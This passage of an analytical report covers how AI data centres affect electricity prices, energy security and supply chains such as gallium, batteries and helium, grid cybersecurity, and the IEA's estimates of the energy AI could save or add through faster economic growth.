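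PJM has considered a less sweeping reform. According to Utility Dive, its board was preparing in July to ask the federal energy regulator to approve new connection terms for data centres and a one-time backstop auction to buy roughly the missing 6.8 GW. PJM's existing rules require such an auction after three consecutive shortfalls of more than one percentage point, and July's shortfall was the second. The effect on households will depend on who pays for the extra capacity. If PJM charges all customers, the auction will improve reliability without sharing the costs more fairly.

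The federal regulator's June order on grid operators' terms for large users could make stronger protections more common. But states still set most retail rates, so households in neighbouring states can have very different protection.

### The case each side makes

Utilities have traditionally charged all customers for new plants and lines because everyone is supposed to benefit. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argues that this assumption fails when a utility builds mainly for a few technology companies. "We're all paying for the energy costs of the world's wealthiest corporations," he told Floodlight in *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*. His argument is convincing for equipment that the utility would not have built without those companies. The environmental group NRDC goes further in *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, saying that tariffs should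 lower other customers' rates.

In the earlier example, a 1 GW data centre that uses 85% of its capacity costs $34 per megawatt-hour to serve. If it pays the system average of $48, it pays about $104 million a year more than it costs to serve. A data centre owner can reasonably ask for a rate based on cost, while NRDC would want other customers to keep some of the surplus.

Manufacturers are also unhappy, and their electricity prices may have risen more than households'. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told Utility Dive that customers should pay for new power plants instead of "overpaying the same legacy plants".

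Utilities reply that new customers help to pay for a grid that needs investment anyway. In an analysis for the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, DeCourcey and Saraswat found that rate increases were concentrated in California and the Northeast and that data centres had generally not caused them, except in parts of PJM. Investor-owned utilities have a financial interest in this argument because they earn a return on what they build. At an allowed return of 10%, every $1 billion of new equipment adds $100 million a year to what they may collect, before operating costs. This gives them a reason to welcome large demand forecasts, so regulators need to check whether the customers in those forecasts are real.

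Technology companies can point to the same evidence and to the steady demand of their sites. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, supports much of their case. It finds that prices have many causes and that some of the largest increases came where demand fell. AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* cites research that found data centres in Virginia have covered their costs so far. The same research found that they might stop doing so if policy does not change, and it projects a price increase of 7% in its middle case and 25% in its highest.

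Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that data centres could add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to annual US consumer inflation in 2030. Most people would not notice such a small increase in their overall cost of living, but it would come entirely through electricity, and customers near crowded clusters of data centres would probably pay a larger share.

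## Energy security

The IEA's definition of energy security includes affordable electricity, reliable access to energy, and the ability to withstand or recover quickly from market shocks. Data centres can lose both reliable access and resilience if a country stops exporting the parts they need, a war blocks fuel and materials, or someone attacks the buildings or the grid. AI also affects grid security because both grid operators and attackers can use it.

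The IEA planned a special report on AI and energy security for 2026, to cover grid connections, supply chains and cybersecurity. The April report may be that one under another name. It is labelled a special report, mentions energy security in its subtitle and covers most of the planned subjects, but deals only briefly with cybersecurity. By November the IEA had also published a newer report, *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, whose title fits the planned work on supplying data centres with power.

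### Components from China

Spencer and Singh identify four groups of components for which AI data centres depend heavily on China.

| Component | What it does in a data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride power chips | Lower the voltage for racks and chips, and control it to protect computing equipment | 99% of refined gallium |
| Silicon carbide power chips | Convert grid power to direct current, raise it to 800 volts and lower it again for the racks | About 50% of supply |
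| Ferrite cores | Carry the magnetic field inside solid-state transformers | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Absorb swings in power use and provide backup | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

Gallium nitride and silicon carbide switch faster than ordinary silicon and waste less power as heat. Solid-state transformers work at high frequencies, which allows a much smaller core. An ordinary steel core would overheat at those frequencies, but the core can be made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic.

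The gallium figure refers to the refined metal, not finished chips. Companies outside China make gallium nitride chips, but nearly all of them need Chinese gallium. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10% of current supply. If other countries refine only 1% of the world's gallium, demand at that level would be ten times their output. The IEA's 2025 report put China's share at 95%, in which case demand would be twice their output.

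Gallium is an extreme case of how concentrated mineral refining is. A single country leads the refining of 19 out of 20 strategic energy minerals, with an average share of 70%, according to *World Energy Outlook 2025*, Down To Earth's coverage of that year's IEA outlook. The IEA expects reducing this concentration to take a long time.

Dependence can also grow without any government restricting trade. Chinese producers of silicon carbide expanded rapidly and pushed down prices, and the leading US producer went bankrupt in 2025. Chinese manufacturers are hard to compete with partly because they use more advanced automation. In battery production, the resulting efficiency accounts for about half of the difference in production costs between the European Union and China.

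Batteries are probably the most pressing dependence. The other three components matter most for 800-volt designs, which few data centres use yet, and operators can keep building conventional designs. But operators already need batteries, and the IEA expects battery storage at data centres to grow four- or fivefold by 2030. Sodium-ion batteries could replace some lithium ones, but almost all sodium-ion battery factories are also in China.

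Trade restrictions have already targeted batteries, battery components and the minerals used in advanced power electronics. Spencer and Singh say supply chains have become more strained over the past year, but they don't estimate how much the restrictions have raised costs or delayed construction.

A ban on battery exports would do less immediate damage than a cut in fuel supplies, because a gas-fired plant stops when its fuel runs out, while an installed battery keeps working for years. The IEA's projection implies that data centres will add 3 to 4 GW of batteries a year, so a six-month halt in deliveries would delay 1.5 to 2 GW. Some operators could still open new sites by smoothing the load with software, although this wastes electricity.

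### Helium and chip making

The 2026 war with Iran disrupted the supply of helium, which chip makers use to cool their machines. Helium conducts heat very well and does not react with other chemicals, so it does not contaminate the chips. Other unreactive gases would be far more expensive, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Spencer and Singh say that none can match helium in making advanced AI chips.

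Helium comes from natural gas, and Qatar, a major gas exporter, supplied roughly a third of the world's helium before the war. Strikes damaged its plants at Ras Laffan, and the state producer declared force majeure, meaning events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, also delayed shipments.

The early estimates of the loss look contradictory. Spencer and Singh cite a cut of around 14% in annual helium exports as of March, but also a temporary loss of about a third of world production. If the first figure refers to Qatar's own exports, it amounts to only about 5% of world supply:

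⅓ × 14% = 4.7%

The figures probably differ because the smaller one describes lasting damage to the plants, while the larger one also includes helium that Qatar could not produce or ship during the fighting. The larger loss has lasted longer than "temporary" suggests. In November, Marketplace still put the share of world supply cut off since the start of the war at about 30%.

Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. Its chip makers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). To replace all of Qatar's supply, Taiwan's other suppliers would have had to deliver more than eight times as much as before, compared with slightly less than twice as much at the 2021 share.

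Buyers have since found other sources, but this has created a new dependence. According to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026), the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to all three by July. In a later article, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026), Wang warns about relying too much on one country again.

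Governments have also begun to protect their own supplies. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last. In October the United States named helium a critical material because of its role in chip making (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Europe was facing a supply squeeze at the time, according to *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (Euronews, 2026). The US decision does not restrict exports, but if Washington banned them too, Asian chip makers would again lose their main supplier.

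So far, chip makers have coped by using helium stocks and buying from several suppliers. They can usually outbid other users because helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip. SK Hynix's record profits this year suggest that its factories have kept running. Disruption to helium supply is a serious risk to chip production, but there is little evidence that it has limited the supply of AI servers as much as the memory shortage has.

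Even a fairly severe helium shortage would have a limited effect on electricity demand. Suppose it cut production of AI servers by a tenth in a year when factories would otherwise have made 20 GW of them. If the missing 2 GW would have drawn half of its rated power on average, data centres would use about 9 TWh less a year:

2 GW × 8.76 TWh per GW × 50% = 8.8 TWh

That is about 1% of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

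### Fuel prices after the Hormuz crisis

The IEA calls the crisis the "largest energy shock in history", and it was still going on in early December, as Evans reports. Data centres are less sensitive to fuel prices than most large electricity users because their computing equipment costs so much more than their power. For an onsite gas plant that needs 8.5 MBtu of gas per megawatt-hour, every extra dollar per MBtu adds $8.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. A 1 GW data centre with a 70% load factor would pay about $52 million more a year:

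6.13 million MWh × $8.50 = $52 million

This is only about 0.1% of the $40 billion to $50 billion that such a site costs to build. The same increase would hurt a steelworks or a household much more, so an energy crisis can also strengthen opposition to data centres that compete for the same electricity.

Location matters more. Data centres in the United States run largely on domestic gas, so they are unlikely to run short, though world prices may affect what they pay. Sites in countries that import gas from the Gulf face higher prices and a risk of shortages. Spencer and Singh think the crisis could influence where companies build and which fuels and technologies they choose, but in April it was too early to tell.

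The IEA has since become more definite about the wider energy system. Its *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) describes a stronger focus on security. According to Evans, the *World Energy Outlook 2026* finds that many countries now see electrification as a way to improve energy security and are paying more attention to domestic energy and resilient supply chains. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, told Carbon Brief that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification.

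Replacing imported oil and gas with electric cars, heat pumps and solar farms could make equipment for data centres harder to get, because these technologies need many of the same batteries, transformers and power chips as data centres. Much of that supply comes from China. A country that made the switch would still be less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, since fuel has to be imported continuously but equipment only when the country expands or replaces something.

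### Attacks on data centres

Spencer and Singh report that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, though they do not name the sites or describe the damage. Batteries and backup generators protect a data centre from a power cut but not from a missile or a drone. Cloud companies therefore keep copies of important data and services in other buildings. The copies offer less protection if those buildings are in the same cluster, where several data centres may depend on one substation or be within range of the same weapons.

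The Middle East currently has a very small share of the world's data centres, so attacks there would barely change global electricity use, although they could cut off banks, hospitals and public services in the region. Much more depends on what companies build next. Developers have planned almost 10 GW of capacity in the region. If all of it were advanced AI capacity, it would cost:

10 GW × $40 billion to $50 billion per GW = $400 billion to $500 billion

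Most of the very large projects are at an early stage, so their owners can still move or cancel them. The threat of attack is therefore likely to affect the region's data centres mainly through investors' decisions and the cost of insurance. Cheap energy will be less attractive if a single strike could destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

### AI as a tool for grid operators

Grid operators usually inspect equipment on a fixed schedule, so a fault that develops between inspections can cause an outage. AI tools for predictive maintenance check sensor data for warning signs, such as unusual temperatures, and alert engineers before the equipment fails. In the United States, such tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers and have significantly reduced outages, according to Spencer and Singh. Their source is C3.ai, which sells the software, and they do not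 say how many outages the tools prevented.

The benefit could still be substantial because buyers wait two to three years for a new transformer. If 1% of the 10,000 transformers would otherwise fail each year, and the software helped engineers prevent half of those failures, utilities would avoid 50 emergency replacements a year.

AI can also help operators use existing power lines more fully. A line's limit depends on how hot it gets, and wind cools it. Many operators set a fixed limit based on cautious assumptions about the weather, but software can estimate a safe limit from current conditions and forecasts. Because heating rises with the square of the current, a line that loses heat 20% faster can carry about 10% more current:

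√1.2 = 1.095

Software that makes better use of existing power lines could help data centres connect sooner. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. The software would reduce some of that delay, but it would not help where a site needs a new line. Many utilities have little reason to choose it, because regulators let them earn a return on physical equipment.

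AI can also make a grid more reliable. In Chile, an AI model that predicts wind power up to 15% more accurately than earlier methods has helped the operator manage the grid and waste less wind power. In eight European countries, an AI platform adjusts heating, ventilation and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings. It controls more than 1.5 million devices and, when the grid is under strain, can reduce demand by 2 GW, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

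### Cyberattacks on the energy system

An attacker who gained control of the European platform could, in principle, switch up to 2 GW of demand on or off at once, more than the 1.8 GW that data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected in February 2025. There is no indication that anyone has attacked the platform, but a utility that connects millions of devices has to protect all of them, including those in customers' buildings.

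Attackers have used generative AI to research targets, write malicious code, get deeper into networks and avoid detection, according to the IEA. Defenders use AI to spot unusual activity, block fraudulent emails and respond to attacks automatically. AI can also guide unmanned vessels that monitor undersea cables and pipelines, which are hard for people to patrol.

According to GreentechLead's *Highlights of IEA report on Energy and AI*, cyberattacks on utilities tripled in four years, equivalent to growth of about 32% a year. AI is probably only part of the cause, although IISD attributes the increase to it. The IEA's data cover 2020 to 2024, and generative AI tools became widely available only in late 2022. The energy sector was also connecting more equipment to networks and relying more on outside suppliers, while keeping old computer systems that are hard to secure. A count of attacks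 also does not show how many succeeded or caused a power cut.

AI may favour attackers at first because they need to find only one weak point, while a utility has to secure old equipment without interrupting supply. Security rules already limit how much data grid operators can share and how they can use AI to control equipment in real time. These rules slow the adoption of useful tools but are a sensible precaution for software that can operate switches. A maintenance tool that only alerts an engineer offers many of the benefits without giving an attacker a direct way to cut off power.

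## AI's effect on energy use outside data centres

AI can change how much energy factories, vehicles and buildings use. For example, software that controls heating more precisely saves energy. But if AI makes the economy grow faster, people will buy more goods and travel more, which uses energy. The IEA's estimates of both effects in 2035 are larger than its projection for data centres, but much less certain.

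Statistics that combine electricity with oil, gas and coal often use joules. A one-watt device uses one joule per second. An exajoule (EJ) is a billion billion joules, or about 278 TWh. In the Base Case, data centres use 1,193 TWh in 2035:

1,193 TWh ÷ 278 TWh per EJ = 4.3 EJ

| | 2035, EJ | Same amount in TWh | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity use, Base Case | 4.3 | 1,193 | Model of server shipments |
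| Possible savings from known uses of AI | 13.5 | 3,750 | Case studies scaled up to whole sectors |
| Extra demand if AI speeds up economic growth | 6 to 19 | 1,700 to 5,300 | Estimates of GDP fed into energy models |

According to Spencer and Singh, the IEA includes only one of the three figures, the one for data centres, in its *World Energy Outlook* scenarios.

### How the IEA estimates the savings

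The 13.5 EJ is about 3% of the 450 EJ of final energy that the world uses today. Final energy is what reaches users, such as petrol in a tank or electricity at a socket. The estimate comes from the Widespread Adoption Case, which the IEA introduced in 2025. The agency takes uses of AI that companies have already tried and assumes that most of the barriers to adopting them disappear by 2035. In simplified form:

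saving = sector's energy use × share that adopts AI × saving per adopter

In road freight, for example, the IEA assumes that 50 to 70% of the sector adopts AI, depending on the country. The result is a saving of just over 1.5 EJ, or about 4% of the sector's energy use. At 60% adoption, each adopter would save about 7%:

4% ÷ 60% = 6.7%

That is a moderate assumption, because studies of AI route planning found fuel savings of 2 to 15%.

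The next table combines sector figures from both IEA reports. The buildings figure, 300 TWh of electricity a year, comes from Energy Digital's *AI's Rising Power Demand Sparks Global Energy Debate*.

| Sector | Possible saving in 2035, EJ |
|---|---|
| Industry | 8 |
| Cars and buses | almost 1.8 |
| Road freight | just over 1.5 |
| Aviation, shipping and rail | about 1.5 |
| Buildings | about 1.1 |

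The total is slightly above 13.5 EJ because of rounding. More than half comes from factories, where the expected percentage savings are small but apply to a lot of energy use. The IEA expects savings of 2 to 6% in energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement, and around 8% in light industry.

Some of the best-documented cases are in buildings. A Swedish municipal company installed AI controls in more than 600 schools and cut their electricity use by around 10%. An Indian office campus that already had a top environmental rating became 7% more efficient. In Singapore, an AI model identified possible savings, without new hardware, of 23% in the energy used to cool a manufacturer's headquarters.

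These cases show that the savings are real in some places, but they are weak evidence of what the average building would save. The owners already had sensors and wanted to try the technology, and companies rarely publish their failures. If adopters saved only half as much as the IEA assumes, total savings would be a little under 7 EJ.

The estimate is conservative in other ways. It excludes power plants, where the IEA thinks AI could save up to $110 billion a year in fuel and other costs by 2035. It also excludes future inventions, such as new battery materials. At a US laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation, and one of them could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%.

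### What stands in the way

In 2025 the IEA saw no momentum towards AI adoption on the scale it had modelled. A year later, Spencer and Singh still described most successes as individual case studies.

In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. From 2018 to 2024, AI specialists' share of staff was on average 40% lower at utilities and at oil, gas and mining companies than in fields like finance, education and technology. The survey has little bearing on the 13.5 EJ of savings, however, because those would come from factories, vehicles and buildings, most of which belong to households or to companies outside the energy sector.

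Limited access to data is another obstacle. Developers need records of energy use to train their models, but utilities often keep these records in separate, incompatible systems and worry about privacy and cyberattacks. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity.

Much of the equipment can't supply data. About 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, compared with 10 to 15% of gas meters, and just over a quarter of cars are digitally connected. This is probably the slowest barrier to remove, because boilers, vehicles and factory machinery last for many years, while a company can hire a specialist within months.

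Even where owners adopt AI, part of the saving may disappear through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. The IEA's 13.5 EJ ignores this effect. According to studies the agency cites, a 10% fall in the price of transport fuel raises consumption by 1 to 3%. Suppose that AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10%, and that drivers respond to the lower cost in the same way:

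- weak response: 0.90 × 1.01 = 0.909, a saving of 9.1%
- strong response: 0.90 × 1.03 = 0.927, a saving of 7.3%

If every sector responded like this, the 13.5 EJ would shrink to between 10 and 12 EJ.

Self-driving cars could have a much larger rebound. They might use 20% less fuel per kilometre, but they could attract people who now take the bus or train. A 25% rise in the total distance travelled by car would cancel the saving.

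AI could also make oil cheaper to produce. The IEA estimates that AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater field by up to 10%, or about $2.50 a barrel. The agency calculated that a $10 fall in the oil price would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit. AI's effect would be much smaller, because deepwater fields supply only part of the world's oil.

### The critics' evidence

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), commissioned by campaign groups, is the most detailed criticism of claims about such savings. It examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, taken from eight documents by the IEA, Google, Microsoft and academic researchers. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic papers, 29% cited company publications, and 36% cited no source.

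Joshi also found weak sources in the IEA's 2025 report. The agency wrote that AI tools could prevent up to half of material waste in construction, but it cited a cost-estimation company's website that provided no data. Its source for a 5% fuel saving at the cruise operator Carnival was a maritime website with no named authors.

Joshi's analysis does not show that the IEA's estimate of 13.5 EJ is wrong. It leaves out the IEA's modelling, and Joshi accepts that some of the examples include measured reductions. Counting citations is also a crude test, because an owner's meter readings can be good evidence even if no journal has published them. But the IEA builds its estimate on individual cases, so weak cases are a good reason to doubt the total.

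Joshi's stronger argument is that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what the analysis calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or recognises objects in images. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar tools. The traditional category is broad, since it includes chatbots trained for one narrow purpose, but Spencer and Singh largely agree with Joshi about the energy involved. They write that the specialised models used to optimise energy systems typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general ones.

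Most of the savings therefore don't depend on the new data centres, so a company can't use savings from a school's heating controls to justify building one for chatbots. But the savings aren't entirely separate from generative AI, because techniques developed for it have also improved specialised models, including those that predict the properties of materials.

### Energy demand from faster growth

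The estimate of 6 to 19 EJ starts from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, begin with experiments on how much time AI saves on individual tasks. They then estimate how many of a sector's tasks AI can help with and how widely firms will adopt it. If AI could help with 40% of the work in a sector, firms used it for half of that work, and it raised output there by 25%, the sector's productivity would rise by 5%:

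40% × 50% × 25% = 5%

A trade model then traces how gains in one sector or country affect others. It covers 76 countries and 45 sectors, according to SUERF's summary of the research, *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*. In the central scenario of *AI meets trade*, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country.

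Spencer and Singh list trials in which AI typically cut the time for writing, programming and customer support by 15 to 50%. They mistakenly report that experienced programmers in a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues took 19% less time with AI, when they took 19% longer. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the mistake matters little for 2035.

The OECD's work implies that AI could make the world's GDP 1.3 to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA put this extra growth into its energy models for each major economy, and world energy demand rose by 0.9 to 2.6%. Each 1% of extra GDP therefore adds about 0.7% to energy demand:

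0.9% ÷ 1.3% = 0.69 and 2.6% ÷ 3.8% = 0.68

Energy demand rises less than GDP because much of the growth is in finance, software and professional services, which use little energy per dollar they earn. Much of it is also in rich countries, where most households already have a car and heat their whole home. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. People in poorer countries are more likely to spend extra income on things that use a lot of energy, but the additional growth there is mostly in China and India.

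At the upper estimate, energy demand in advanced economies would stay roughly flat between now and 2035 instead of falling, and demand in emerging and developing economies would grow by 16% instead of 13%.

The executive summary of the April 2026 report gives the effect on energy demand as 1 to 4%, but the chapter's range of 0.9 to 2.6% would round to 1 to 3%. The IEA probably confused it with the effect on GDP, which does round to 1 to 4%. The chapter's figures imply total demand of about 700 EJ in 2035, so an upper estimate of 4% would be 28 EJ rather than 19 EJ.

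The range also covers only part of the disagreement among economists. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.92 to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, while Goldman Sachs estimated 7%. If energy use rose 0.7% for each 1% added to GDP, Acemoglu's estimate would mean roughly 4 to 8 EJ of additional energy use, and Goldman Sachs's roughly 34 EJ.

### Adding the three together

Spencer and Singh decline to combine the three quantities into a net effect because the estimates differ too much in scope and certainty. The table shows what the net effect would be, in exajoules, under different assumptions about savings and growth, with data centres at 4.3 EJ throughout.

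| Share of savings achieved | No extra growth | Low growth estimate | High growth estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.3 | +10.3 | +23.3 |
| A quarter | +0.9 | +6.9 | +19.9 |
| All | −9.2 | −3.2 | +9.8 |

A single number would clearly be misleading, since even the sign depends on the assumptions. The quantities also measure different things:

- **Starting point.** The 4.3 EJ is everything data centres use, including ordinary computing and the 1.7 EJ they already used in 2025. The other two figures are changes from what would otherwise happen. Counting only data centres' growth since 2025 would lower every result in the table by 1.7 EJ.
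- **Type of energy.** The growth estimate appears to include energy lost in power plants, while the other two leave it out. Data centres need about 2 EJ of fuel and other primary energy for each exajoule of electricity, based on the supply mix projected for 2030 and typical power plant efficiencies. If 5 EJ of the savings is electricity, the bottom row would run from about −4 EJ with low growth to +9 EJ with high growth, almost the same as before.
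- **Shared causes.** Heavy use of AI would raise both economic growth and data centres' electricity use, so a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. Savings on energy bills could also contribute to growth.

These problems make a precise total impossible, but a range is still possible. The IEA was less cautious in 2025, when it directly compared the emissions AI could save with those from data centres. It estimated that widespread adoption of AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, nearly five times what data centres would emit in the Base Case, though it warned that rebound effects could cancel the benefit.

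That comparison left out the effect of faster economic growth. The possible savings of 1.4 billion tonnes were about 4% of the energy sector's projected emissions, which implies a total of 35 billion tonnes, or 50 million tonnes per exajoule. At that rate, faster growth would add 300 to 950 million tonnes. With the 350 million tonnes that the IEA now projects for data centres, AI would cause emissions of 650 million to 1.3 billion tonnes. Factories, transport companies and building owners would have to achieve 46% to 93% of the possible savings to offset them.
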